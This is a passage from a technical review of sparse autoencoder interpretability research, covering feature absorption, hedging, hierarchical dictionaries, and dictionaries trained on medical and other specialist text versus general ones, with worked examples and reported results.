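This is also exact, whatever $\delta$ is. The only thing that changes is the total strength on $g + h$, which is $2 - \delta$. Suppose 100 notes mention diabetes and 5 of them record ketoacidosis. Without absorption the strengths add up to $95 + 5 \times 2 = 105$, and with full absorption they add up to 100. Training minimises this sum, so it pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where the diabetes feature is silent on all five ketoacidosis patients. (The proof lets the decoder direction grow longer than one. If all directions must have length one, the total on $g + h$ falls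 from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1, so the incentive is weaker but still there.)

Chanin and colleagues trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four known concepts. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. A dictionary with a fixed number of active features showed the same pattern even though it had no sparsity penalty, because absorption frees one of those places for another feature.

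In medicine, one finding rarely implies another without exception. When the researchers let the narrower concept appear on its own 5% of the time, the general feature still fired when both concepts were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Nerve damage often occurs with diabetes but also with heavy drinking, so it might weaken the diabetes feature without turning it off. Whether that lowers recall depends on the threshold the user sets.

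### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, a concept with undisputed labels. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word, and compared each probe with the closest feature in the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. No dictionary matched the probes. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

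One feature in layer 3 looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead. That feature's direction had a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. It fired about five times as strongly, though, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the letter from the "short" feature's direction.

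They measured splitting by adding features to a small probe one at a time, and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08, because one feature covered lowercase l and the other uppercase L. They counted absorption only when none of a letter's features fired, the full probe still classified the word correctly, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out features that fire weakly and cases where several features absorb the letter together.

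Nobody seems to have run this test on diagnoses. First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because thousands of words start with each letter, while diabetes has perhaps a few dozen subtypes and complications. Absorption should also matter less in a long document. A discharge summary for ketoacidosis will usually contain the word "diabetes" somewhere else, and the diabetes feature can fire there. Absorption should matter more in a one-line triage note or problem-list entry.

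### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace to the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has room for one feature and sees 100 diabetes notes, 20 of which also record diabetic retinopathy. Let both concepts have perpendicular directions of length one. A feature that points exactly along diabetes reconstructs 80 notes perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on each of the others, 20 in total. If the feature tilts towards retinopathy by an angle $\theta$, the total error becomes

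$$E(\theta) = 80\sin^2\theta + 20\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The slope at $\theta = 0$ is $-40$, so a small tilt lowers the error. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 13 degrees, where the error is 15.3 and the feature contains roughly a quarter as much retinopathy as diabetes. Chanin and colleagues got the same ratio when they trained a one-feature dictionary on artificial data with these proportions. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the narrower concept never occurs without the general one, so mixing it in causes no extra firing.

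A strict hierarchy like this one produces no false alarms, but the feature fires about 24% more strongly on patients with retinopathy, which a reviewer might mistake for severity. Looser correlations, such as the one with metformin, do cause false alarms. In the artificial data, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging between two loosely correlated concepts, but not between concepts that tend to exclude each other. In that case, the feature picks up a negative share of the missing concept. Few patients have both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, so a type 2 feature in a dictionary with no type 1 feature would partly mean "not type 1".

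The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so *Feature Hedging* measures hedging indirectly. The researchers added 64 new features to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones, compared with their movement along random directions. An old feature that had been mixing in a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was far worse at 4,096 features and below, but it was above zero at every width. In one case they added a single feature, which fired on style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most was for the HTML attribute that links a page to its style sheets.

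A dictionary's width presumably matters relative to the number of concepts in the text, so 4,096 features might be plenty for letters from a diabetes clinic. But some medical dictionaries are very small, and medical findings are heavily correlated. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole abdominal CT scan, radiology report or set of lab results. They obtained 343 features for scans, 627 for lab results and 3,315 for reports. Some features could only be described by combining distinct findings. The researchers can't tell whether this is due to the embeddings, the dictionary or the frequent co-occurrence of those findings. Hedging would produce this pattern, but so would the other explanations.

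### Does training on medical text help?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that a dictionary trained on broad data has too few places for medical concepts, so its features fragment and absorb one another, and that training on medical text alone mitigates this. Their dictionaries do reconstruct medical text better and get better interpretability scores, but neither result is evidence about absorption. In the ketoacidosis example, the reconstruction was perfect at every value of $\delta$. Interpretability scores could miss absorption too, because they come from testing a label on a sample of texts, and a random sample of texts where the diabetes feature is inactive will rarely include one about a patient with ketoacidosis.

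The argument is more convincing for hedging, because when more features are available for medicine, metformin and retinopathy are more likely to get their own, and the diabetes feature no longer has to represent them too.

In theory, a dictionary trained on medical text should mostly be more prone to splitting and absorption than a general one. It has room for more features per medical concept, so it might divide type 2 diabetes by drug, complication and stage of kidney disease. It is also more likely to have a feature for ketoacidosis, without which a dictionary can't absorb diabetes into ketoacidosis. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to how often the two concepts occur together, so the reduction is 100 times as large if ketoacidosis is 100 times as common in the training text.

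Specialist text can also make concepts harder to separate. Intense thirst and frequent urination are the classic early symptoms of diabetes, and exam questions, which make up most of O'Neill and colleagues' training text, tend to mention them together. If two symptoms always appear as a pair, a single feature can reconstruct both perfectly, with one active feature instead of two. That feature would be misleading on a real patient who has only one of the symptoms, perhaps because of a urinary infection.

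Medical training probably reduces hedging and increases splitting and absorption. That may be a net benefit, but someone would have to measure it. The first-letter test can't be applied directly because it relies on the model giving a one-token answer. Chanin and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by measuring how much of the probe's direction each active feature adds to the reconstruction. Applied to diabetes, it would flag notes where the probe detects the disease, the diabetes features are inactive, and a ketoacidosis or retinopathy feature adds most of the diabetes direction.

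### The same training data, different features

How a dictionary divides up diabetes also depends on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one between dictionaries with different starting weights. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found more overlap between smaller dictionaries trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M (42%) than between those trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

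Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest counterpart in another fired on stray characters inside words. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur, so features for rare diagnoses may be especially hard to find again in another dictionary. The share of features that dictionaries had in common fell as they got wider and rose with longer training.

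The number of dictionaries to check before concluding that a feature for diabetic retinopathy is missing depends on how the chance of recurring varies between features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated this by training 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another dictionary 75% of the time, well above the overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, though the model, layer and width were different. Few features were near that average, because most recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. If a retinopathy feature belonged to the stable group, its absence from one dictionary would be strong evidence of a gap. If it had only a 5% chance of appearing in any run, there would be a 60% chance that ten dictionaries all lacked it.

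The unstable features in GPT-2 fired less than half as often as the stable ones, mostly responded to word fragments and punctuation, and had little effect on the model's predictions when removed. It is unclear whether features for rare medical concepts behave the same way. As a group, the unstable features of different dictionaries cover much the same part of the activation space, but each dictionary divides it differently. A dictionary with no retinopathy feature may therefore still reconstruct retinopathy from a mixture of other features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones most likely to recur. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but the selection may discard features for rare diseases.

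Vaidyanathan and colleagues report better agreement for very broad disease categories. They trained a new dictionary on a medical model, and its category directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those from the original dictionary. This is weak evidence that individual features match. Each category direction is a decoded difference in average feature strengths, which equals the difference between the average reconstructions. Two accurate dictionaries will roughly agree on that difference even if their features divide up the space differently.

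### Dictionaries with a hierarchy built in

Some newer designs try to keep the general feature and the narrow one active together. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. It orders its features and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{128,\,512,\,2048,\,\dots\}} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x) \right)$$

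Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. If the diabetes feature is among the first 128 and the ketoacidosis feature is not, turning off the diabetes feature for ketoacidosis patients leaves a large error in the first term, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

The drawback is that hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, and the first 128 features form a very narrow one. Chanin and colleagues show that hedging and absorption affect the general feature's encoder in opposite ways: hedging adds a share of the narrow concept, and absorption subtracts one. They therefore gave the inner levels less weight. In an artificial example with one general concept and three narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary and the Matryoshka design on several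 tests. They don't expect any single weight to suit every concept.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder instead. It uses matching pursuit, an older method that picks the feature closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. This recovered the structure of artificial concept trees better than other designs did, but it doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains a merged direction for diabetes with ketoacidosis, that direction matches $g + h$ better than the plain diabetes direction does (1.41 against 1), so the encoder picks it first. Nothing is left after the subtraction, so the diabetes feature does not activate.

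*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a stricter design, in which each general feature has its own small dictionary of narrower features, available only when the general feature is active. A feature for type 1 could then never fire without its parent.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on images. It linked two features as parent and child when the general one was nearly always active alongside the narrow one. Most designs produced only two levels. A Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active features reached five or six. Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on one of the main image models. The design with built-in parents fired consistently because its structure requires it, but its "narrow" features were often broader than their parents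 or had no clear meaning. When parent and child were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. This is a milder form of absorption, and none of the designs removed it. Two levels would be enough for diabetes and its types, but not for type 2 diabetes with kidney disease at a given stage.

No one seems to have tested any of these designs against a medical ontology, meaning an expert-built hierarchy of medical terms. *Tree SAE* (2026), a more recent hierarchical design, still measures absorption with the first-letter test. Holland and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs on hospital data, but they used diagnosis codes as outcomes to predict, not as a hierarchy to compare the features with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) evaluates Matryoshka SAEs on CT and MRI scans using a flat list of 138 labels for anatomy, imaging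 settings and patient details.

The closest thing to a test of features against an ontology comes from biology. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a Matryoshka SAE trained on wildlife photographs, with level sizes set to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the species tree. For each feature, the researchers took the 16 photographs that activated it most and measured how far down the tree the species' shared ancestors were. Features from later levels had more recent shared ancestors on average. This suggests that the levels run from general to specific, but it doesn't show that any feature corresponds to a particular group, such as the order of owls.

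A medical version could use existing expert hierarchies of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, already use such hierarchies to build representations from language-model embeddings, though without a learned dictionary. A researcher could take each general diagnosis and its subtypes and count how often the feature for the general diagnosis fires when the feature for a subtype does. The score would depend on the choice of hierarchy. The International Classification of Diseases, which hospitals use for coding diagnoses, puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes among the endocrine diseases and gestational diabetes in the chapter on pregnancy. A dictionary that grouped all three under diabetes would score lower, even though most doctors would find that grouping sensible.

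## Dictionaries trained on specialist text: how they are built and what they gain

Researchers build specialist dictionaries in five main ways, which differ in the training text, the starting weights, and whether the dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation or only what a general dictionary misses. The choice of method matters for anyone who wants to interpret the features, because two dictionaries can reconstruct activations on medical text about equally well even though one has new medical features and the other has slightly adjusted versions of the general ones.

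### Five recipes

Let $\ell_w(x)$ be the usual loss on one activation $x$ (squared error plus sparsity penalty) for a dictionary with weights $w$, and let $D$ be a collection of specialist text. Training from scratch starts with random weights and minimises the average loss on that text:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell_w(x)\big]$$

O'Neill and colleagues built their medical dictionaries this way. Every place in such a dictionary is available for medicine, but it also has to relearn features for grammar and punctuation, possibly from a small corpus.

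Fine-tuning minimises the same loss on the same text but starts from the weights of a general dictionary, so it has features for grammar from the beginning. The loss does not penalise the removal of features that medical text doesn't need, so training may overwrite them.

The residual recipe leaves the general dictionary unchanged and trains a small second dictionary to predict its errors. If the general dictionary reconstructs $x$ as $\hat{x}_G$, the second one reads $x$ and produces an estimate $\hat{e}_w(x)$ of what is missing:

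$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\big\lVert (x - \hat{x}_G) - \hat{e}_w(x) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big]$$

The final reconstruction is $\hat{x}_G + \hat{e}_w(x)$. In the drug example, a second dictionary with a single feature along the missing direction $\tfrac{1}{3}(1,-2,2)$ would fire at 3 on the dangerous sentence and not fire on the harmless one. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the two dictionaries together would reconstruct both sentences exactly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and omits the constant term from the second decoder, so the second dictionary adds nothing when none of its features fire.

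Retrieval is for teams that have only a little specialist text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a small seed sample, search the model's pretraining corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune a general dictionary on what they find. They also try replacing the average loss with a tilted one, which for a batch of $N$ examples is

$$\tilde{L}(t; w) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell_w(x_i)}\right)$$

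When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is the largest loss in the batch. If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, and each token gets a quarter of the weight in the training step. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 3.67, and the worst token gets 95% of the weight. Muhamed and colleagues set $t$ to 500 and to a billion, so each step depends almost entirely on the token the dictionary reconstructs worst. This should improve the reconstruction of text about rare diseases, but also of garbled lab tables, which a dictionary may reconstruct just as badly.

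Mixing adds specialist text to the general corpus $G$ and trains one dictionary on both, with a share $\alpha$ of specialist text:

$$\min_w\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\ell_w(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell_w(x)\big]$$

A fairly small share of medical text might be enough. In the invented figures used earlier, the drug interaction had to occur 1,000 times per billion tokens to be included in the dictionary. A mixture with about 9% medical text reaches that number if the cut-off stays the same.

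Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team therefore mixed synthetic text about bioweapons into the training data. In the new dictionary, the most important feature for predicting harmful biology prompts fired on passages about modifying pathogens. The team reported this informally, without numbers, and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* mentions a follow-up in which classifiers for harmful biology prompts also worked better with the new dictionary.

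The term "Specialized SAE" is ambiguous in this literature. A 2024 comparison on the forum LessWrong uses it for the residual recipe. Muhamed and colleagues use it for a general dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text, which is much closer to what the LessWrong comparison calls fine-tuning. Readers of the claim that "specialized SAEs find rarer features" need to check which recipe it is about.

### The medical dictionaries for Gemma 2

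O'Neill and colleagues make the strongest case for medical dictionaries. They combined six public sets of medical questions into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens, and put every example into the same format so that the dictionaries wouldn't need many features for layout. They then trained JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general dictionaries for the same models.

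Fifty million tokens is little text for training a dictionary, but the relevant concepts appear often in a specialist corpus. In the invented figures, the drug interaction appears once in 100,000 tokens of medical text, so the 49 million training tokens contain it 490 times. A web corpus would need 4.9 billion tokens to include it as many times.

At every sparsity the team tried, the medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope did. They also recovered more of the loss, and their reconstructions were closer in direction to the real activations. The team then had GPT-4o-mini describe up to 1,000 features per dictionary and scored them with the detection and fuzzing tests of Paulo and colleagues. The medical features got higher F1 scores. They include features for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the inner ear. The paper's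 examples from Gemma Scope are mostly about ordinary words, such as "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the error analysis of Engels and colleagues. A linear map predicted less of the medical dictionaries' errors than of Gemma Scope's. They conclude that their dictionaries have captured most of the linear structure in medical text, and suggest that researchers may need to question training ever larger general dictionaries.

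### How much of the gain is about medicine

Training used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, and the paper doesn't mention setting any text aside for testing. The labels were certainly tested on text used in training, since that evaluation ran over 49 million tokens of the same dataset. Memorisation is probably a small problem, because the dictionaries were trained on each token only about once. But the widest dictionary has one feature for every 47 training tokens, so many of its features could fit just a handful of exam questions.

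The bigger problem is that the corpus is narrow, and a held-out sample of the same questions wouldn't help with that. About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from medical entrance exams. None are ward notes, discharge summaries or referral letters. Putting every question into one format may make this worse. Muhamed and colleagues found that repeated passes over a small seed sample improved a dictionary on text of the same kind but made it worse on text from the same field in another format. They suspect that the dictionary had fitted the template. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test a second clinical corpus, so they can't rule out the same problem in their dictionary.

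Gemma Scope is also an imperfect baseline because Google trained it separately, on far more text and with different settings, so it differs in more than the kind of training text. The Qwen dictionaries in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* provide a cleaner comparison, though for chat rather than medicine. They differ only in their training text, and the researchers scored each on both kinds of text, using 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

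| Training text | Variance explained on chat | Active features on chat | Variance explained on the Pile | Active features on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

The chat dictionary is about six points better than the Pile dictionary on chat and about six points worse on the Pile. Each uses fewer active features than the other on its own kind of text. A dictionary trained on exam questions may also do better on exam questions and worse on other text, by a similar amount. It isn't obvious whether it would do better or worse on discharge summaries, which share the medical vocabulary but have abbreviations, lab tables and half-sentences unlike anything in an exam.

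Another problem with the label comparison is that the medical dictionary appears to have about 65,000 features and the Gemma Scope one about 32,000. It is unclear which one this favors. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which can be easier to describe precisely, but Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels got worse as dictionaries got wider.

The example features are also limited evidence, because they show that the medical dictionary has features for some clinical concepts but not that Gemma Scope lacks them. The ten from the medical dictionary and the nine from Gemma Scope have the same average F1, 0.95, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. Some of the medical dictionary's features are not very medical. One fires on negation, and another on "lapse", as in "prolapse".

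I find the error analysis harder to interpret than the paper suggests.

It measures both the predictable part of the error and how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained after the best linear prediction of the error is added to the reconstruction. In an invented example, a general dictionary leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and a linear map predicts half of that, so 20% remains. A medical dictionary leaves 25% unexplained and the map predicts a tenth of that, so 22.5% remains. The medical dictionary has the smaller total error but the larger remainder. O'Neill and colleagues report this pattern, in which the medical dictionaries have less predictable errors and a larger nonlinear remainder, although they also describe that remainder as smaller.

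If the remainder is larger, then Gemma Scope plus a linear correction fitted to medical text would reconstruct medical text better than a medical dictionary with the same kind of correction. The correction would not help with interpretability, because it has no features to read. But the comparison suggests that some of the gain in explained variance may come from fitting a dense component of medical text better, which does not require new clinical features.

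The paper's discussion says that steering experiments confirm more precise control with the medical features, and its abstract mentions human evaluations of the features, but the paper reports neither the experiments nor the evaluations.

Despite these caveats, a dictionary trained on medical exam questions reconstructs activations on such questions better than Gemma Scope does, as expected from the frequency argument. It is still unknown whether the dictionary has features for more clinical concepts, and whether those features work on a patient's chart.

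### Fine-tuning against the residual recipe

The 2024 LessWrong comparison is small, but it directly examines whether specialist training produces new features. It uses the middle of the first-generation Gemma 2B model and textbook collections of one to ten million tokens each, on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. For each subject, it compares fine-tuning, training a small dictionary from scratch, and the residual recipe.

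The comparison measures how much of the general dictionary's damage to the model each recipe repairs:

$$\frac{L_{G} - L}{L_{G} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's prediction error with its real activations, $L_G$ the error with the general dictionary's reconstruction, and $L$ the error with the specialist one. This scale is more demanding than the usual loss recovered. If the three errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1, the specialist dictionary removes 75% of the error added by the general dictionary. On the usual scale, if the error is 10.0 when all activations are set to zero, the score would rise from 95% to about 99%.

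Fine-tuning and training from scratch did slightly better on this measure than the residual recipe, but fine-tuning barely changed the features. On ordinary web text, the fine-tuned features fired at nearly the same frequencies as the originals. Their directions were also very similar, especially in the encoder, and the same snippets activated them most, so labels based on those snippets would stay the same. Fine-tuning apparently improved the reconstruction of physics text by making a great many existing features slightly more suited to physics.

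Features from the residual recipe were rarer on web text than those from either alternative, and less similar to the general dictionary's features. Two people blindly rated how specific features were to mathematics, using 100 random features from the residual dictionary and 100 from the one trained from scratch. The residual features scored higher, and the result was similar for biology. This makes sense given the objective, because a small dictionary trained from scratch needs many of its features for verbs and commas, which the general dictionary already covers for the residual one.

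The comparison covers one model and a few subjects, and its author calls the conclusions tentative. Low similarity to a general dictionary is weak evidence that a feature is new. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed that changing only the random start leaves many features unmatched. Similarity is more informative about fine-tuning, where high values show that little has changed.

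Koriagin and colleagues compared the recipes with far more text, one billion tokens per domain. Their domains were chemistry, Russian and debates at the United Nations. They began with a general dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B that had about 50 active features per token. The residual dictionary added 1,024 features, about five of them active at a time. They also tried adding 1,024 new features to the general dictionary and training only those, and "stitching", which means fine-tuning the whole dictionary and then copying the 1,024 most changed features back into the original. These are the results for chemistry:

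| Recipe | Variance explained, chemistry | Variance explained, general text | Active features, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 57.1% | 71.9% | 50 |
| Residual dictionary | 71.6% | 71.9% | 50 |
| New features added and trained | 72.6% | 71.4% | 52 |
| Stitching | 59.0% | 71.5% | 50 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7% | 44.8% | 95 |

Full fine-tuning works by far the best on chemistry but ruins the dictionary for general text. That might be acceptable to a hospital that only needs the dictionary for clinical notes. It would be a problem for anyone who wants to compare a model's behavior on notes with its behavior on other text, or who relies on labels written for the general dictionary.

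The stitching result fits the LessWrong finding surprisingly well. Fine-tuning raised the variance explained on chemistry by 26.6 points, but the 1,024 features that changed most brought only 1.9 of those points with them. The improvement was apparently spread over the whole dictionary instead of sitting in a set of new chemistry features. (Another possibility is that the copied features work only in combination with the ones left behind.)

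The residual features in this study got better labels than the general ones, with an average detection score of 0.75 against 0.67. However, Koriagin and colleagues scored the residual features on chemistry text and the general features on educational web pages. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the same features can score quite differently on two corpora, so the gap may come mostly from the text rather than the dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues also looked up the nearest general features for five residual ones. The general features nearest to one for oxygen in chemical contexts concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. But the general feature closest to one for energy values in chemistry was related to it, since it concerned chemical reactions.

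Training a residual dictionary takes a fair amount of text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the second dictionary could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed features fired when they shouldn't have. The interference became negligible after about 200 million tokens. By this standard, the medical questions that O'Neill and colleagues used and the textbooks in the LessWrong comparison would both be too little text. A team with enough text could combine several residual dictionaries. When Koriagin and colleagues ran all three of theirs at once, the variance explained on chemistry fell only from 71.6% to 71.1%. A hospital might do the same with separate dictionaries for radiology reports and drug charts.

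### Retrieved text, rare words and biographies

Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic about fine-tuning. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 features for the same layer of Gemma 2B. Using a sample of only 9,200 tokens from physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, the general corpus on which the dictionary had been trained, and fine-tuned the dictionary on the retrieved text. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on OpenWebText as a whole, which separates the effect of physics text from the effect of further training.

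They compared several ways of finding the text. One ranked passages by the words they shared with the seed. Another, dense retrieval, used a neural network to turn passages into vectors and picked those closest to the seed. They also tried re-ranking the results by whether a training step on a passage would lower the dictionary's loss on the seed. They tested every dictionary on 4.8 million tokens of physics papers and on 700,000 tokens of physics instructions and answers, a format that the seed did not contain.

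All the retrieved texts beat the baseline on physics papers. Word matching worked poorly on the instructions, while dense retrieval worked well on both, and re-ranking its results helped only slightly. The ordering was largely the same for toxic text. For medicine, this suggests that a few pages of clinical notes could be enough to find useful training text, as long as the pretraining corpus contains something similar. Privacy rules keep most real notes off the web, so a search might return mainly textbooks, case reports and health advice.

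To look for rare concepts, the team listed the ten tokens whose probability each feature's direction raises most, then measured the share of tokens in physics papers that appeared on at least one list. The dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text covered clearly more of the rare tokens than the baseline, and many of these were physics terms. The tilted loss increased this coverage further.

The tilted loss also made the features broader, so they fired on more text. Muhamed and colleagues see a trade-off, in which broad features miss fewer cases but are less precise for steering. Labels predicted the activity of the tilted features better than that of the baseline's features. Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss brought no such improvement, even though it reconstructed physics text better. Broad features may simply be easier to describe, so better predictions don't necessarily mean that the tilted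 features are more useful to a specialist.

The paper's best-known number comes from a different experiment, on short professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then removed features involved in detecting gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The main measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of profession and gender, such as male nurses.

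| | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned dictionary | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General dictionary cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut dictionary, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain of 12.5 percentage points in the first column shrinks to half a point once the classifier is retrained on the same biased data. The results in the lower rows are more impressive, because fine-tuning on eight million retrieved tokens largely repaired a dictionary that had lost seven-eighths of its features, and retraining alone was no substitute. A general dictionary with few features for the domain might benefit in the same way.

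There are three reasons for caution about this result. The researchers picked the gender features by using labelled data to measure their effect on the classifier, so the experiment doesn't test whether a person could have found them by reading the features. The fine-tuned dictionary also had 908 features above a small activation threshold, against 602 for the general one, so some of its advantage may come from having more features to remove. Finally, the task turned out to be easy. Marks, who helped develop the removal method, points out that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and is therefore less confident that the method will work on harder problems.

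### Did fine-tuning change the features or not?

In the LessWrong comparison, fine-tuning barely changed the features, while Muhamed and colleagues found that it helped the dictionary capture more rare concepts. Both studies started with a general dictionary for the same layer of the same model and fine-tuned it on roughly ten million tokens, so the model and the amount of text can't explain much of the disagreement.

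The most likely explanation is that the two tests measured different halves of the dictionary. The LessWrong comparison found that the encoders in particular barely changed, and the encoder determines when a feature fires and therefore which snippets people use to label it. The rare-token test measures only the decoder. It is also very sensitive, because a slight change in a feature's direction can put a new word among its top ten without changing when the feature fires.

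A general feature might fire on text about things lasting or wearing out. After fine-tuning on physics, its direction might shift slightly towards "half-life", and "half-life" would then appear on its list. This would count as a gain on the rare-token test. But a person looking at the snippets would see the same durability feature as before, and the dictionary would still have no feature that fires only on half-lives. If that is what happened, the two results are compatible, and the LessWrong result matters more for someone who wants to use the dictionary to read a medical chart.

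Muhamed and colleagues' own label scores are also consistent with this, since fine-tuning with the ordinary loss did not improve them. Their biography experiment fits less well, because more features were active after fine-tuning, but it used a different model, a higher learning rate and dictionaries in every layer. The amount of training also matters. After a billion tokens, Koriagin and colleagues' fine-tuned dictionaries had changed so much that they no longer worked on general text.

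Running the rare-token test and the encoder comparison on the same fine-tuned dictionary would be an easy way to check this explanation. If the rare-token score has risen but the encoders have barely changed, the score does not measure the kind of coverage that matters for an audit.

### Has anyone repeated the medical result?

As of late 2026, no one seems to have replicated O'Neill and colleagues' comparison on medical text, or made a similar comparison of specialist and general dictionaries in law, finance or code. Newer papers use both kinds of dictionary, but most use only one or the other.

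In law, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses public dictionaries for Qwen and Gemma models. It selects the features that best predict whether a passage contains a given legal factor and tests them on new passages. This test can show whether a general dictionary is good enough for a particular factor, but not what a dictionary trained on court decisions would add.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict O'Neill and colleagues. It applies a general dictionary to MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma. The dictionary explained 99.72% of the variance on 100 medical prompts and 99.74% on 100 general ones. These scores are weak evidence of transfer because, as Delisle and Tan warn, a few enormous activation values can dominate this measure in Gemma models, and scores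 this high leave almost no room for a difference to appear. The paper also found one feature that fires far more strongly on medical prompts and another that fires far more strongly on general ones. This shows that the dictionary can distinguish medical text from general text, but not that it has features for particular diagnoses.

A better-matched comparison comes from images. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses dictionary features to choose which photographs to train a classifier on, and compares dictionaries trained on the target photographs with one trained on ImageNet, a large general collection. With a tenth of the photographs selected, accuracy on a set of North American birds was 43.0% with the specialist dictionary and 42.9% with the general one. On a second set of bird pictures, accuracy for the worst group was higher with the general dictionary, at 68.6% against 63.4%. ImageNet contains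 many birds, so this is a weak test for a domain that the general data lacks.

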